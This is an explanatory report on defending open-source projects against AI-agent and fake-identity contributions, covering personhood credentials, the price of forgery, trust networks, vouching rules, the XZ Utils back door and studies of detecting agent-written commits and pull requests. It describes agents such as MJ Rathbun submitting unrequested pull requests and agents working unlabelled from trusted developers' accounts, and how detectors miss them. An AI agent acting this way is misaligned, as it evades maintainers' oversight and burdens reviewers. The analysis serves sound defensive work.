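World's credentials have attracted buyers too. In May 2023 the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that they were on sale for as little as $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* reports that the buyers were in China, where the project did not operate, and the sellers were in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data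 black market problem* cautions that BlockBeats did not make clear whether the iris scans on offer were genuine or had worked.

The company denied having a problem with iris scans on the black market, but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. It said its main concern was the resale of verified World IDs, which it had plans to contain.

In August 2024, police in Singapore arrested five people. Three of them had allegedly recruited others to sign up for Worldcoin (now World) and then paid cash to take over their accounts and tokens, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four men and one woman arrested for suspected involvement* (2024). The suspected offence was providing payment services without a licence, not misusing an identity. Worldcoin told DL News that it was not under investigation and had no connection with the suspects. CryptoSlate reported that a Singaporean minister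 warned the public against transferring access to a World ID. In 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT blamed World for a black market in verified accounts, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

This evidence makes it likely that people have sold credentials, but it doesn't show how many people have done so. The several hundred cases are only those the company noticed, and buyers and willing sellers have little reason to report a sale.

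Ohlhaver and colleagues describe two technical remedies that World has considered. The first would let people return to an Orb for a new World ID that cancels the old one, so buyers would risk losing what they had paid for, much as they did on Idena. World did not yet offer this in December 2023. The second is a face check on the holder's phone, though World concedes in its white paper that it cannot fully trust a device the user controls. A face check could expose a stranger using Ana's credential, but it would not stop Ana's agent from using it, because Ana is there to look into the camera.

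### The price of forgery

If every system can fail in this way, a project may want to know how much it costs to make one fail. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) proposes rating each system by the cost in dollars of obtaining one false identity that the system accepts. The price covers any method, including forged documents, bribes and payments to real people. By this measure, it doesn't matter whether Idena's operators were single attackers with many identities or organisers of many colluding people.

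Porobov's method finds the price of forging an identity by offering people money to give theirs up. An organisation sets up a fund for people who have passed a particular check. Any of them may claim a set payout, but claiming it permanently destroys their identity in that group. The organisation starts with a low payout and raises it in small steps. A few people may cash in for reasons of their own, but when a sudden wave of claims arrives, the current payout is the price of forgery.

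The result depends on how much money is in the fund. Let c be the cost of each additional false identity, F the attacker's set-up cost and n the number of identities the attacker can cash in. In Porobov's model

price = c + (F + profit) / n.

Since n is the size of the fund divided by the payout, an attacker who only breaks even needs a payout of

c / (1 − F / fund).

If an attack costs $1,000 to set up and another $30 per credential, a fund of $2,000 lets the attacker break even at a payout of $60 per credential. The break-even payout falls to $37.50 with a fund of $5,000 and to just over $30 with $100,000. If the fund holds $1,000 or less, no payout covers the attacker's costs. The price of forgery therefore means little without the size of the prize, and Porobov's method records both.

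One objection is that this pays attackers. Porobov replies that the money buys information, that the fund caps the loss, and that companies already pay researchers to report security flaws. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* objects that a system built on dollar scores favours the rich. Porobov answers that every check already has a price, which only attackers know.

The proposal has not yet produced a measured price for any system. It may also overstate the cost of borrowing an identity, because people who claim the payout lose theirs for good and may ask more for that than for lending it for a week.

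### What a credential is worth to a contributor

Porobov advises keeping the value of the prize below the price of a credential. Nobody appears to have published a dollar value for getting into an open project, so the following figures are invented, except for the $30 that BlockBeats reported.

For example, an operator might use an agent to build an impressive programming profile and value each merged pull request at $10. If the project allows three open requests per credential and each stays open for two weeks, one credential admits 3 × 26 = 78 requests a year. If one in 20 is good enough to merge, an average of 3.9 are merged, which are worth $39 to the operator, so an extra credential is worth buying at $30.

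With a limit of one open request, the credential admits 26 requests a year and the gain falls to $13, so buying a credential is no longer profitable. Banning holders after five rejections works even better, because the operator can then expect only about a quarter of a merged request before the ban, worth less than $3. But beginners also get rejected, so the ban will exclude some people worth keeping.

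The comparison applies only to extra identities. An operator who already has a credential can connect an agent to it for free, so even a $1,000 price would not deter someone with a single agent. Some gains are also far larger than any plausible price, and $30 would hardly have deterred whoever spent two years becoming an XZ maintainer.

### Agents with a person's proof

Since March 2026, World's AgentKit has offered an open way to connect a credential to an agent. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that a person who has visited an Orb can register one or more agents. Each agent can then show a website that a unique person backs it, without revealing who. World calls this a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

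The agent signs a message with a key, and the website looks up the key in a public register to confirm that it belongs to a verified person. Browserbase, for example, which runs web browsers for agents, checks the proof only when a session starts and treats the session as verified until it ends.

In June, World opened AgentKit to individuals. It supports coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, as well as OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*. In October, the company announced a version of World ID to help businesses tell whether an agent represents a real person (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026)).

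A delegation could be more specific. Ana might sign a statement allowing one named agent to open pull requests at one project until Friday, and the project's maintainers could refuse anything outside those terms. They would then know what she had permitted, but not whether she had read the code it submitted.

A credential delegated this way no longer separates people from agents. The website lets an agent do the work and checks only whether a person is behind it and how many other agents that person has. A project that bans agents could refuse delegated proofs, but this would exclude only operators who declare their agents. Others could let an agent use an ordinary credential, and the project couldn't distinguish this from a person using it. Accepting delegated proofs at least gives operators a reason to label their agents honestly.

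### Is a limit per person enough?

World defends the limit as valuable in itself. In posts that EconoTimes summarises, the company argues that websites will need limits on requests and purchases because the number of agents can grow indefinitely while the number of people cannot. A World Foundation engineer made a similar case to DL Research, arguing that charging agents for access does not share out scarce things such as tickets fairly, because agents that can pay may take them all.

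Exa, a search service for AI systems, already applies such a limit. Each verified person gets 100 free requests a month across all their agents, according to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*. After that, the agents have to pay. This suits a search company because a request costs it about the same whether a person or an agent sends it.

Nobody appears to have tested a limit of this kind in an open project, but judging by the figures already given, World's defence would work well against one operator with many accounts. An account that needs only a phone check and a CAPTCHA costs about 28 cents in the United States, so 1,000 of them cost $280. At $30 each, 1,000 personhood credentials would cost $30,000. The $30 price comes from a single outlet's report in 2023, but even at $3 each, a large campaign would cost about ten times as much as it does now.

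The case for limiting open requests per credential is weaker where credentials change hands easily. Idena had roughly 15,000 accounts in May 2022, and its three largest controllers held an average of about 950 each. A project that accepted Idena accounts and allowed three open requests per account would have let those controllers open an average of about 2,850 requests each.

Like a limit on accounts, a limit on open requests per person does little when many people have one agent each. If 400 people each have three open requests, maintainers who review 60 requests a week could face 20 weeks of work. Lowering the limit to one would still leave almost seven weeks of work, and would also slow down every human contributor.

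A limit would not have stopped the agent MJ Rathbun's single request to Matplotlib either. If its operator had registered it with World, the maintainers would have learned only that one real but unnamed person was behind it. But they could then have barred that person's other agents too.

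## Vouching, reputation and webs of trust

A personhood credential does not show how its holder behaves. Maintainers can also consider a newcomer's reputation, which is based on past work, or rely on vouching, where they admit a newcomer on the word of someone trusted who knows them. Several projects now require one or the other before anyone will look at a stranger's code.

Douceur showed that simply counting vouchers fails, because a party with many accepted identities can supply them all. Later researchers looked instead at the pattern of links between members.

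### Bounding false identities by their links

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) treats a community as a network in which each link joins two people who know each other well, such as colleagues or relatives, and trust each other not to create false identities. An attacker can add a million false identities and link them to one another, but can link one to an honest member only by winning that person's trust. Yu and colleagues call such a link an attack edge. If there are few attack edges, the false identities form a large region with only a narrow connection to everyone else.

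A random walk, which starts at one member and follows a randomly chosen link at each step, can reveal this bottleneck. Some networks are fast mixing, meaning that even a short walk ends at a point almost independent of where it started. If there are n honest members and g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a random honest member crosses into the false region with probability at most gl/n. With a million honest members, 50 attack edges and 20 steps, that probability is at most one in a thousand.

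In SybilGuard, every member sends out walks, and one member accepts another if enough of their walks meet. Honest members' walks mostly stay among honest members, so they are likely to meet if they are long enough. To stop an attacker from sending in unlimited walks, each member decides in advance which outgoing link follows each incoming one. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction then follow the same route from there. All the walks that enter over one attack edge merge into a single path, and a path of limited length has room for only a limited number of identities.

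Under SybilGuard, the number of false identities admitted over each attack edge grows roughly as √n log n. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced this to log n. In experiments on an artificial network with a million honest members, each attack edge let in about 2,000 false identities under SybilGuard and about 10 under SybilLimit. At those rates, an attacker could get the following numbers of false identities accepted, however many they created.

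| Attack edges | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 500 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | No limit | 200,000 |

SybilGuard's guarantee fails above about 15,000 attack edges in a network of this size. SybilLimit's advantage grows with the community, because log n increases by only half between a million members and a billion. At a billion, SybilLimit would admit about 15 false identities per attack edge and SybilGuard about 95,000. Yu and colleagues also proved that no defence based on mixing can do much better than SybilLimit, since each attack edge always lets in some false identities.

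An agent with one account and one trusting friend could still pass, while a genuine beginner who knows nobody would fail.

### Fake accounts on real networks

SybilLimit's guarantee requires that attackers have few links to honest members and that the honest members form a fast-mixing network, meaning that where a random walk ends soon stops depending on where it started. To test the fast-mixing assumption, Yu and colleagues used data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, an index of computer science papers. They found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were long enough.

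The 2017 survey *Systems Applications of Social Networks* describes less encouraging later measurements, in which walks from some members took longer to mix, or become independent of their starting point. Longer walks are more likely to cross into the false region. Walks mixed much faster when researchers deleted the members with the fewest links, as they had done when evaluating SybilGuard and similar systems. In an open project, many of those members would be newcomers, the people a maintainer most needs to assess.

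Fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, did not fit the assumption that such accounts have many links to one another and few to real users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied about 660,000 accounts that the company had banned and found that about 80 per cent had no link to any other fake account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fake accounts, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to real users. That is about 155 links to real users, or attack edges, for each fake account, whereas an attacker facing SybilLimit needs only one for every ten fake accounts.

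Most links between fake accounts seem to have been accidental. Their operators used software that sought out popular users, some of whom were fakes that accepted every request. The sample includes only accounts that Renren caught, so other fakes may have behaved differently. But the sample is very large, and every connected group of fakes in it had more links to real users than between its own members.

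Behaviour identified fake accounts more reliably than their position in the network did. Real users accepted 26 per cent of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79 per cent of those from other real users. Fake accounts also sent requests faster, and their friends rarely knew one another. On a test set of 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, a simple rule that combined these signs caught 98.7 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of real users. At those error rates, if one account in 100 were fake, only about two thirds of flagged accounts would be fake. The rule also depended on operators wanting many friends quickly, so an agent that sends one pull request a week would not stand out in the same way.

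In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues measured how easily programs could make friends on Facebook. For eight weeks they ran 102 fake accounts, which posted random quotations and sent friend requests. Of 5,053 randomly chosen strangers, 19.3 per cent accepted. The accounts then approached 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 54.6 per cent accepted. The rate rose to as much as 80 per cent when the account and the user had enough friends in common. Facebook blocked only 20 of the accounts, all after users had reported them as spam.

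Each accepted friend request made the next one easier, because people assumed a mutual friend vouched for the account, even when that friend had never met its owner. Those programs, from 2011, mostly repeated other people's words, but an agent today can also hold a conversation.

Neither study tested the kind of link SybilGuard requires. Yu and colleagues meant strong real-life relationships, which they explicitly distinguished from friendships in online chat rooms. But contributors to open projects often know one another only through their work online. If a project counts those contacts as trust, it will have many weak links, but if it insists on closer relationships, it will exclude most of its contributors.

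### The Linux kernel's web of trust

The Linux kernel project requires applicants for a kernel.org account to have two colleagues sign their key using PGP, a long-established system for signing and encrypting messages. These signatures form a web of trust. The web protects the kernel's more powerful accounts, but strangers can send patches without an account, so it does little to reduce the number of patches that maintainers have to read.

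LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation group behind a proposed replacement, identifies two weaknesses in the present system. The web is useful only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, but developers may have good reasons to keep some relationships private. Maintaining the collection of keys also takes a lot of manual work, which falls to one administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev. That work is worthwhile for the kernel but hard to justify for tens of thousands of smaller projects.

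The replacement, also known as Linux ID, would use verifiable relationship credentials. Suppose Ana has worked with Bo, a kernel developer. Their software sets up a private channel using a pair of identifiers, and each of them signs a credential recording the relationship. If Ana later replaces her key, her identifier stays the same, so Bo does not have to vouch for her again. The design is meant to let Ana use such relationships as evidence without publishing a list of everyone she knows.

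A project could also issue membership credentials, which Ana could show to other projects. If it gave each person only one, they would also count as personhood credentials. But the software that issues and accepts credentials for Ana may be an AI agent. A relationship credential issued that way is good evidence only if she supervises the agent's decisions.

The group tried out its technology at a one-day event in 2026, where 200 people used an app to exchange relationship credentials. They formed more than 650 connections with one another, an average of at least six each, and more than 250 with AI agents. Although the event tested the software well, it was a poor test of trust because many people attend such events to meet strangers, and SybilGuard requires close relationships. A project would have to ask how two people know each other as well as whether they hold a credential.

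LF Decentralized Trust aimed to have a version ready for the kernel's maintainers to review at their summit on 8 October 2026. Reed and colleagues promised to demonstrate, in a talk the day before, that the system was "ready to be adopted by kernel.org". No decision to adopt it appears to have followed.

### Vouching before the first pull request

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, applies vouching much earlier. Under its contribution rules, newcomers must first describe what they want to change and why, in their own words and without AI. If a maintainer approves, they may send pull requests; otherwise, software automatically closes any they send. People who had contributed before the rule also had to apply. Contributors may use AI to write the code, as long as they can explain it without AI's help.

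Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, had just released Vouch when Willison described it in *Vouch* (2026) on 7 February. The software keeps a plain text list of people whom a project has approved or "denounced". The Ghostty project denounces people who repeatedly break its rules or submit poor work.

A maintainer who approves such a request has usually learned very little about the person. The maintainer is relying on a short message from a stranger, which an agent can write, rather than on shared work as in the kernel project. The rule may still save time, because a short message is quicker to read than code. Suppose 100 newcomers apply, 60 of them with worthless AI-generated work. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing everything takes about 33 hours. If each request takes two minutes to read and the maintainers reject only the 60, the total falls to about 17 hours. If half of the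 60 get through, the total is about 27 hours. The rule takes more time than it saves only if the maintainers approve more than 90 of the 100.

Ghostty's rule also makes it less useful to abandon an account with a bad reputation, because a new account starts out unapproved. Vouch has a more lenient setting that blocks only people on the denounced list. This setting spares honest newcomers from having to apply, but it also lets denounced people return under new accounts.

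Projects can also import one another's lists, so that approval at one counts at the others. Honest contributors then need to apply less often. But one mistaken approval could admit an agent to every project that shares the list, and one unfair denunciation could exclude a person from all of them. Vouch, unlike SybilLimit, does not bound the damage from a misplaced link. Vouch's documentation describes it as experimental.

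Vouch also lets bots and collaborators with write access skip the check. A bot that a project has installed for routine work shouldn't have to apply, but the exemption also lets through an agent working from a trusted developer's account.

Godot Engine (2026), which makes free software for building video games, chose a reputation rule instead. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs explicit permission from maintainers before adding a feature or substantially reorganising code. Beginners can start with bug fixes and documentation. Godot acknowledges that the rule creates a barrier, but aims not to cut off the supply of future maintainers. An agent could also reach four merged requests, but the maintainers would at least have received four changes they considered worth keeping.

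Code hosts have made such restrictions easier to apply. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests each outsider may have open at once. Drafts do not count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without letting them change the code directly. Later that month, GitHub let projects restrict new issues to collaborators as well.

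The caps still let a stranger submit one good fix, whereas a rule that admits only collaborators excludes every newcomer, human or not. The exemption list is a mild form of vouching because it lets trusted people exceed the caps without excluding everyone else.

### XZ Utils and the limits of earned trust

All these systems assume that a contributor who has earned trust will keep deserving it. The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, is the best-known counterexample. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes to the project's overworked maintainer. Other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Investigators later suspected these accounts belonged to the same operation, which would make the campaign partly a Sybil attack.

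Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, published versions with a hidden back door that could have given an attacker access to many servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it that March after noticing that remote logins had become about half a second slower. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the infected versions.

Two years of good work had shown that the contributor was capable and patient, but not that they had good intentions. The work also did not reveal who the contributor was, since the name was false and probably used by people working for a state. The SybilGuard paper by Yu and colleagues had already described how a false identity can behave well at first and then cause far more damage than its earlier work was worth, for example by storing someone's backup faithfully and later deleting it.

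The kernel's two-signature rule might not have stopped such a person, because Jia Tan had real colleagues who knew the work. Relationship credentials would have helped more if they required meetings in person, since the attackers would have had to send someone who might be recognised. A state can send an employee to a conference, so these measures would have made the attack more expensive and riskier without ruling it out.

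Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that limits on outsiders address the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. One of his two examples is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages using stolen credentials. In both attacks, the malicious releases came from already trusted accounts. Chiang concludes that projects lack the capacity to review work and need to manage permissions better. For example, a rule requiring a second person to approve every release would apply equally to a newcomer, a veteran and an agent using a veteran's account.

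Agents could make attacks that depend on patience more common. It took people two years to build one trusted identity at XZ, which limited how many such attacks anyone could carry out. An operator with many agents could keep contributing usefully to dozens of projects at once, at least where the agents' work is good enough to merge.

Some agents have already begun to build contribution histories, though not necessarily for malicious reasons. MJ Rathbun sent pull requests to several projects within days, and TomWikiAssist published several Wikipedia articles, but neither had time to become a trusted member of a project. Other agents work from a trusted developer's account and benefit from the history that developer built.

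### The cost to newcomers

Friedman and Resnick showed that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can easily take new names. SciPy's contributors have debated how much is reasonable. Jake proposed that first-time contributors write all their code themselves. He described people who paste an issue into a coding agent and immediately open a pull request, and argued that reviewing such work amounts to prompting the model indirectly. His own first contribution changed two words of documentation and took him "far too long to figure out", but it taught him how the project worked. He feared that beginners who use AI would never learn this.

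A contributor who supported a softer version pointed to mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors. Its maintainers are generally neutral about AI, but they close new contributors' pull requests if these are mostly generated code with little human input. They want people who will stay and learn how the program works. The same contributor worried that a complete ban would go too far, because AI can also help beginners find their way around unfamiliar code.

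The strongest objection concerned people who never intend to stay. Some of SciPy's most valuable contributors maintain other software that depends on it, and they move on after finding and fixing a real fault. Such a person might use AI to solve the problem before reading SciPy's rules, and would then have to redo the work by hand. The contributor who raised this thought any rule based on a person's record at the project was arbitrary. An expert from another project is also new to SciPy, so a record there alone cannot distinguish that expert from a beginner or an agent.

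Others wanted to judge effort instead. One had spent an afternoon correcting two typos, with the maintainers in the same room, because every step was new. This contributor thought that someone who fixes two or three typos is probably a person learning, while 57 corrections across 32 documents suggest an automatic tool. Someone else replied that the difficulty of a task varies from person to person, and that maintainers really judge quality, which takes experience. The participants also considered requiring newcomers to explain how they found a problem and why it mattered.

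One participant observed that most of these measures rely on people who read and follow the rules, who had never been the problem. A ban on AI for first-time contributors would block a beginner who declares a small use of AI, but might let through someone who uses AI without saying so. The discussion had not reached a decision by August 2026.

Some evidence suggests that occasional contributors are already finding it harder to get their work accepted. *AI Code Is Cheap. Open Source Maintainers Pay the Bill*, published by travis.media, describes a July 2026 study of more than two million pull requests and issues in 294 projects. The study estimated that the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged was 18 per cent lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The article takes this to mean that less of the work was useful, but greater suspicion of strangers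 among maintainers could also explain some or all of the fall.

curl found a way to discourage poor submissions without making newcomers prove themselves first. After ending its cash rewards, the project returned to HackerOne, a site for reporting security faults, and kept the rewards switched off. travis.media writes that worthless AI-generated reports then became less of a problem, even as the total number of reports grew. SciPy has no such payment to withdraw. One participant in its debate thought that the people behind the flood mainly wanted their names in the project's history, and every contributor whose work SciPy merges gets that.

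## Recognising agent work from its content

When a newcomer has no record and nobody to vouch for them, the maintainer can still examine the contribution itself. Many maintainers believe they can recognise an AI's work, and several research groups have built software that tries to do the same. Theorists have worked out limits on how well any such software could perform.

### A limit on every detector

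A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

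Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that no detector's AUROC can exceed a limit set by how much AI text differs from human text. They measure this difference as total variation distance (TV), the largest gap any rule can achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if people and the AI are equally likely to write each possible text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

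A detector that wrongly flags a share r of human texts can therefore catch at most r + TV of the AI texts. Applying this limit at every threshold gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Best possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch if it wrongly flags 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that accusing someone of plagiarism calls for detection performance like that in the last row, which is possible only if human and AI texts hardly overlap.

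The theorem does not show how large TV is for any real model. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that it would shrink as models got better at imitating people. They trained small networks on artificial text, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and compared four sizes of the early language model GPT-2. For GPT-2, they had to sort the vocabulary into five groups and compare sequences of groups instead of words. In both experiments, larger models came closer to the original text. This is weak evidence about models that write whole articles. The bound also implies that TV must be large if a detector performs well.

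### One submission or a whole history

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a small difference becomes visible in enough samples from the same source. If the TV for one sample is δ, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)).

If the difference between human and model writing halves, a detector needs four times as many samples to tell them apart. Chakraborty and colleagues add that a model is unlikely ever to match human writing exactly, because people write in so many ways.

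Suppose agents use a certain phrase in 60 per cent of their contributions and people use it in 40 per cent, and their contributions are otherwise identical, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. Flagging every contribution with the phrase would catch 60 per cent of agents' contributions and wrongly flag 40 per cent of people's. With 25 contributions from each account, flagging accounts that used the phrase more than half the time would catch about 85 per cent of agents and wrongly flag about 15 per cent of people. With 101 contributions from each, the figures would be about 98 and 2 per cent.

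In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Their main practical example is a social media account with many posts. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that the original bound leaves out both the number of texts available and their length. A teacher with a single student essay has only its length to rely on.

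A first pull request is like the student essay. A longer one is easier to judge because each sentence counts as a further sample, but many pull requests contain only a few sentences. An established account is more like the social media account, and because GitHub histories are public, a maintainer can also look at its contributions to other projects.

The result for many samples assumes that they all come from a person or all from an AI, but many developers write some changes themselves and leave others to an agent working from the same account. If an account in the example were half human and half agent, it would use the phrase in half its contributions, and the maintainer's rule would be as likely to label it human as agent. Even a correct verdict on the account would not show who wrote its latest change. Samples that resemble one another also add less information, so Chakraborty and colleagues'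 formula for dependent samples requires more of them. An agent that fills in the same template every time therefore gives a maintainer much less evidence than the number of its contributions suggests.

### Commits without signatures

Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on single commits. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories, covering three 15-month periods: before AI assistants, after assistants arrived, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when coding agents were in wide use. They identified the work of five agents by the signatures the agents leave voluntarily, then removed those signatures, along with tool names and links, to see whether a detector could still recognise the agents.

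The researchers trained each detector on some repositories and tested it on others. The main test used 2.7 million commits from the last period, 5.9 per cent of them by agents. One type of detector used the words and code in each commit, and another used 32 measurements, such as message length and the number of lines changed per file.

| Detector | AUROC | Share of flags that were right | Share of agent commits caught |
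|---|---|---|---|
| Words in message and code | 0.859 | 33% | 50% |
| Words in message only | 0.859 | 32% | 53% |
| Code only | 0.716 | 15% | 39% |
| 32 measurements | 0.792 | 18% | 47% |

In 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, the detector in the first row would flag about 88, roughly 29 by agents and 59 by people. It wrongly flags only about 6 per cent of human commits, but because people made most of the commits, most of its flags are wrong. Even among the 1 per cent of commits scored as most suspicious using the 32 measurements, only 32 per cent were by agents.

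Most of the signal came from the commit messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human message. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed had an AUROC of 0.789, almost the same as with all 32 measurements. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the first detector's AUROC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600.

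Such a detector is likely to misclassify people who explain their changes at length. This is a problem for projects that ask newcomers to explain their work fully. People also write longer messages than they did before AI assistants, which further narrows the difference in length between their messages and those of agents.

A general-purpose AI model was not clearly better at spotting agents than the 32 measurements. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, against 0.783 for the measurements, a difference that could be due to chance.

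Agents missing from the training data are even harder to recognise. Horikawa and colleagues removed one agent at a time, along with every repository where it appeared, and tested whether the detectors could still recognise it. The detector that used words and code had an AUROC of only 0.524 for Claude Code, barely better than guessing, and 0.630 for Copilot. The detector that used the 32 measurements scored about 0.70 for both, but with a threshold chosen on the other agents, it caught only 0.5 per cent of Claude Code's commits. Results for Cursor, Devin and Google Jules were much better, though they rest on far fewer commits.

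Detectors can also lose accuracy when an agent's habits change. One trained on June 2025 data had an AUROC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip came when fewer of Copilot's messages followed its usual templates. For Claude Code, the same detector's share of correct flags rose from 3 to 32 per cent over the period because Claude Code's share of the commits grew from 0.3 to 10.8 per cent, not because the detector became better at telling Claude Code from people.

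### Balanced tests of pull requests

A pull request usually contains more text than a single commit. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a detector on pull requests by people and by the five most common coding agents, with the agents' names and signatures again removed. It reached an F1 score of 0.89, where F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of agent pull requests caught. With only the title and description, it scored 0.85. It scored 0.81 when Ghaleb used only projects with both agent and human pull requests and tested the detector on projects left out of training.

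These figures look much better than Horikawa and colleagues' 33 per cent, mainly because half of the pull requests in Ghaleb's test came from agents. A detector with an F1 of 0.89 in a balanced test classifies roughly 89 per cent of each group correctly. If agents sent only 5.9 per cent of pull requests, about 34 per cent of those it flagged would be from agents. With an F1 of 0.81, the share would be about 21 per cent.

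The code alone again revealed little, with an F1 of 0.65. Research on human programmers, by contrast, has found that coding style is the best clue to who wrote a program. Ghaleb suggests that agents produce conventional code and differ mainly in how they describe it.

An earlier study by Ghaleb, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, reports a more impressive figure, an F1 of 97.2 per cent, for a program that identified which of five agents had written a pull request. All 33,580 pull requests were by agents, so the result doesn't show whether the program could recognise a person's work. Ghaleb nonetheless recommends the method to maintainers for flagging likely AI work.

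The two studies also disagree about which features identify some agents. The first found that multi-line commit messages were the best clue to OpenAI Codex, and concluded that Codex wrote unusually detailed ones. *AgenTag* measured the direction of the difference and found that Codex stands out because its messages are short. A maintainer relying on the first study would have looked for long messages instead of short ones.

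All these tests contain some mislabelled data, such as the 5 per cent of supposedly human pull requests mentioned earlier that carry explicit AI markers. Ghaleb's detector, which had no access to those markers, rated 87 pull requests labelled human in the same dataset as more than 90 per cent likely to be AI work, and 39 per cent of those 87 carried markers. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes are therefore correct, so their flags may be right more often than the tests suggest. Horikawa and colleagues say they cannot tell in which direction wrong labels bias their own results.

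### How maintainers judge

Most maintainers use no detector. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, looked at how maintainers decide. They searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar term, such as "AI spam". After removing 173 unrelated matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. Transformers, a library for running AI models, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, together accounted for 42 per cent of them.

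The earliest request that a maintainer called "slop" dated from July 2024, and there were very few until the autumn of 2025. The monthly number rose from 13 that September to 50 in October. It reached 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed at about that level until the study ended in July. Part of the increase may come from wider use of the word "slop". The total is a lower limit, because many maintainers close such requests without labelling them.

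Raskin and colleagues read the discussions and recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each request. Maintainers sometimes gave several reasons. The most common reasons are below, along with one of the rarest.

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 |
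| The changes had no value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
| An AI had signed the work | 7 |

Many of these reasons would justify closing a request whoever wrote it, but they are weak evidence that an AI was involved, since beginners also misunderstand projects and send pointless changes. Only seven cases include direct evidence in the form of an AI's own signature. At the start, 13.9 per cent of contributors admitted to using AI, and another 1.6 per cent did so when a maintainer asked.

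Nobody knows how many of the other judgments were right. Only 4.1 per cent of contributors protested, and a few of those protests were abusive. Raskin and colleagues take the low figure as some reassurance that mistakes were rare, but a beginner whose first attempt is labelled "slop" by a maintainer may leave without protesting. The pull requests were also ordinary in size. The median one had a single commit and changed two files, the same as in a study of pull requests from before AI coding tools.

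Maintainers merged fewer than 1 per cent of these requests, compared with about 85 per cent in the older study. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. This saves time, and a project can reasonably reject poor work without proving where it came from. However, the labels are much less useful as a record of which contributors were agents.

### Detectors for prose

Journals and Wikipedia receive mostly prose, often in long passages, and detectors do far better with it. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and Wikipedia text. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's general-purpose model, each caught 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. Gemini had only the text and a written instruction.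 Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one.

If these rates held at a journal where AI wrote 5.9 per cent of submissions in full, more than 99 per cent of the flags would be right. The rates also imply a TV of at least about 0.97 for the test texts. Better models have not so far become harder to detect on long passages of this kind, contrary to what Sadasivan and colleagues expected. Length probably explains much of the contrast with commits. The documents averaged 751 words, which gives a detector many more samples than a ten-word commit message.

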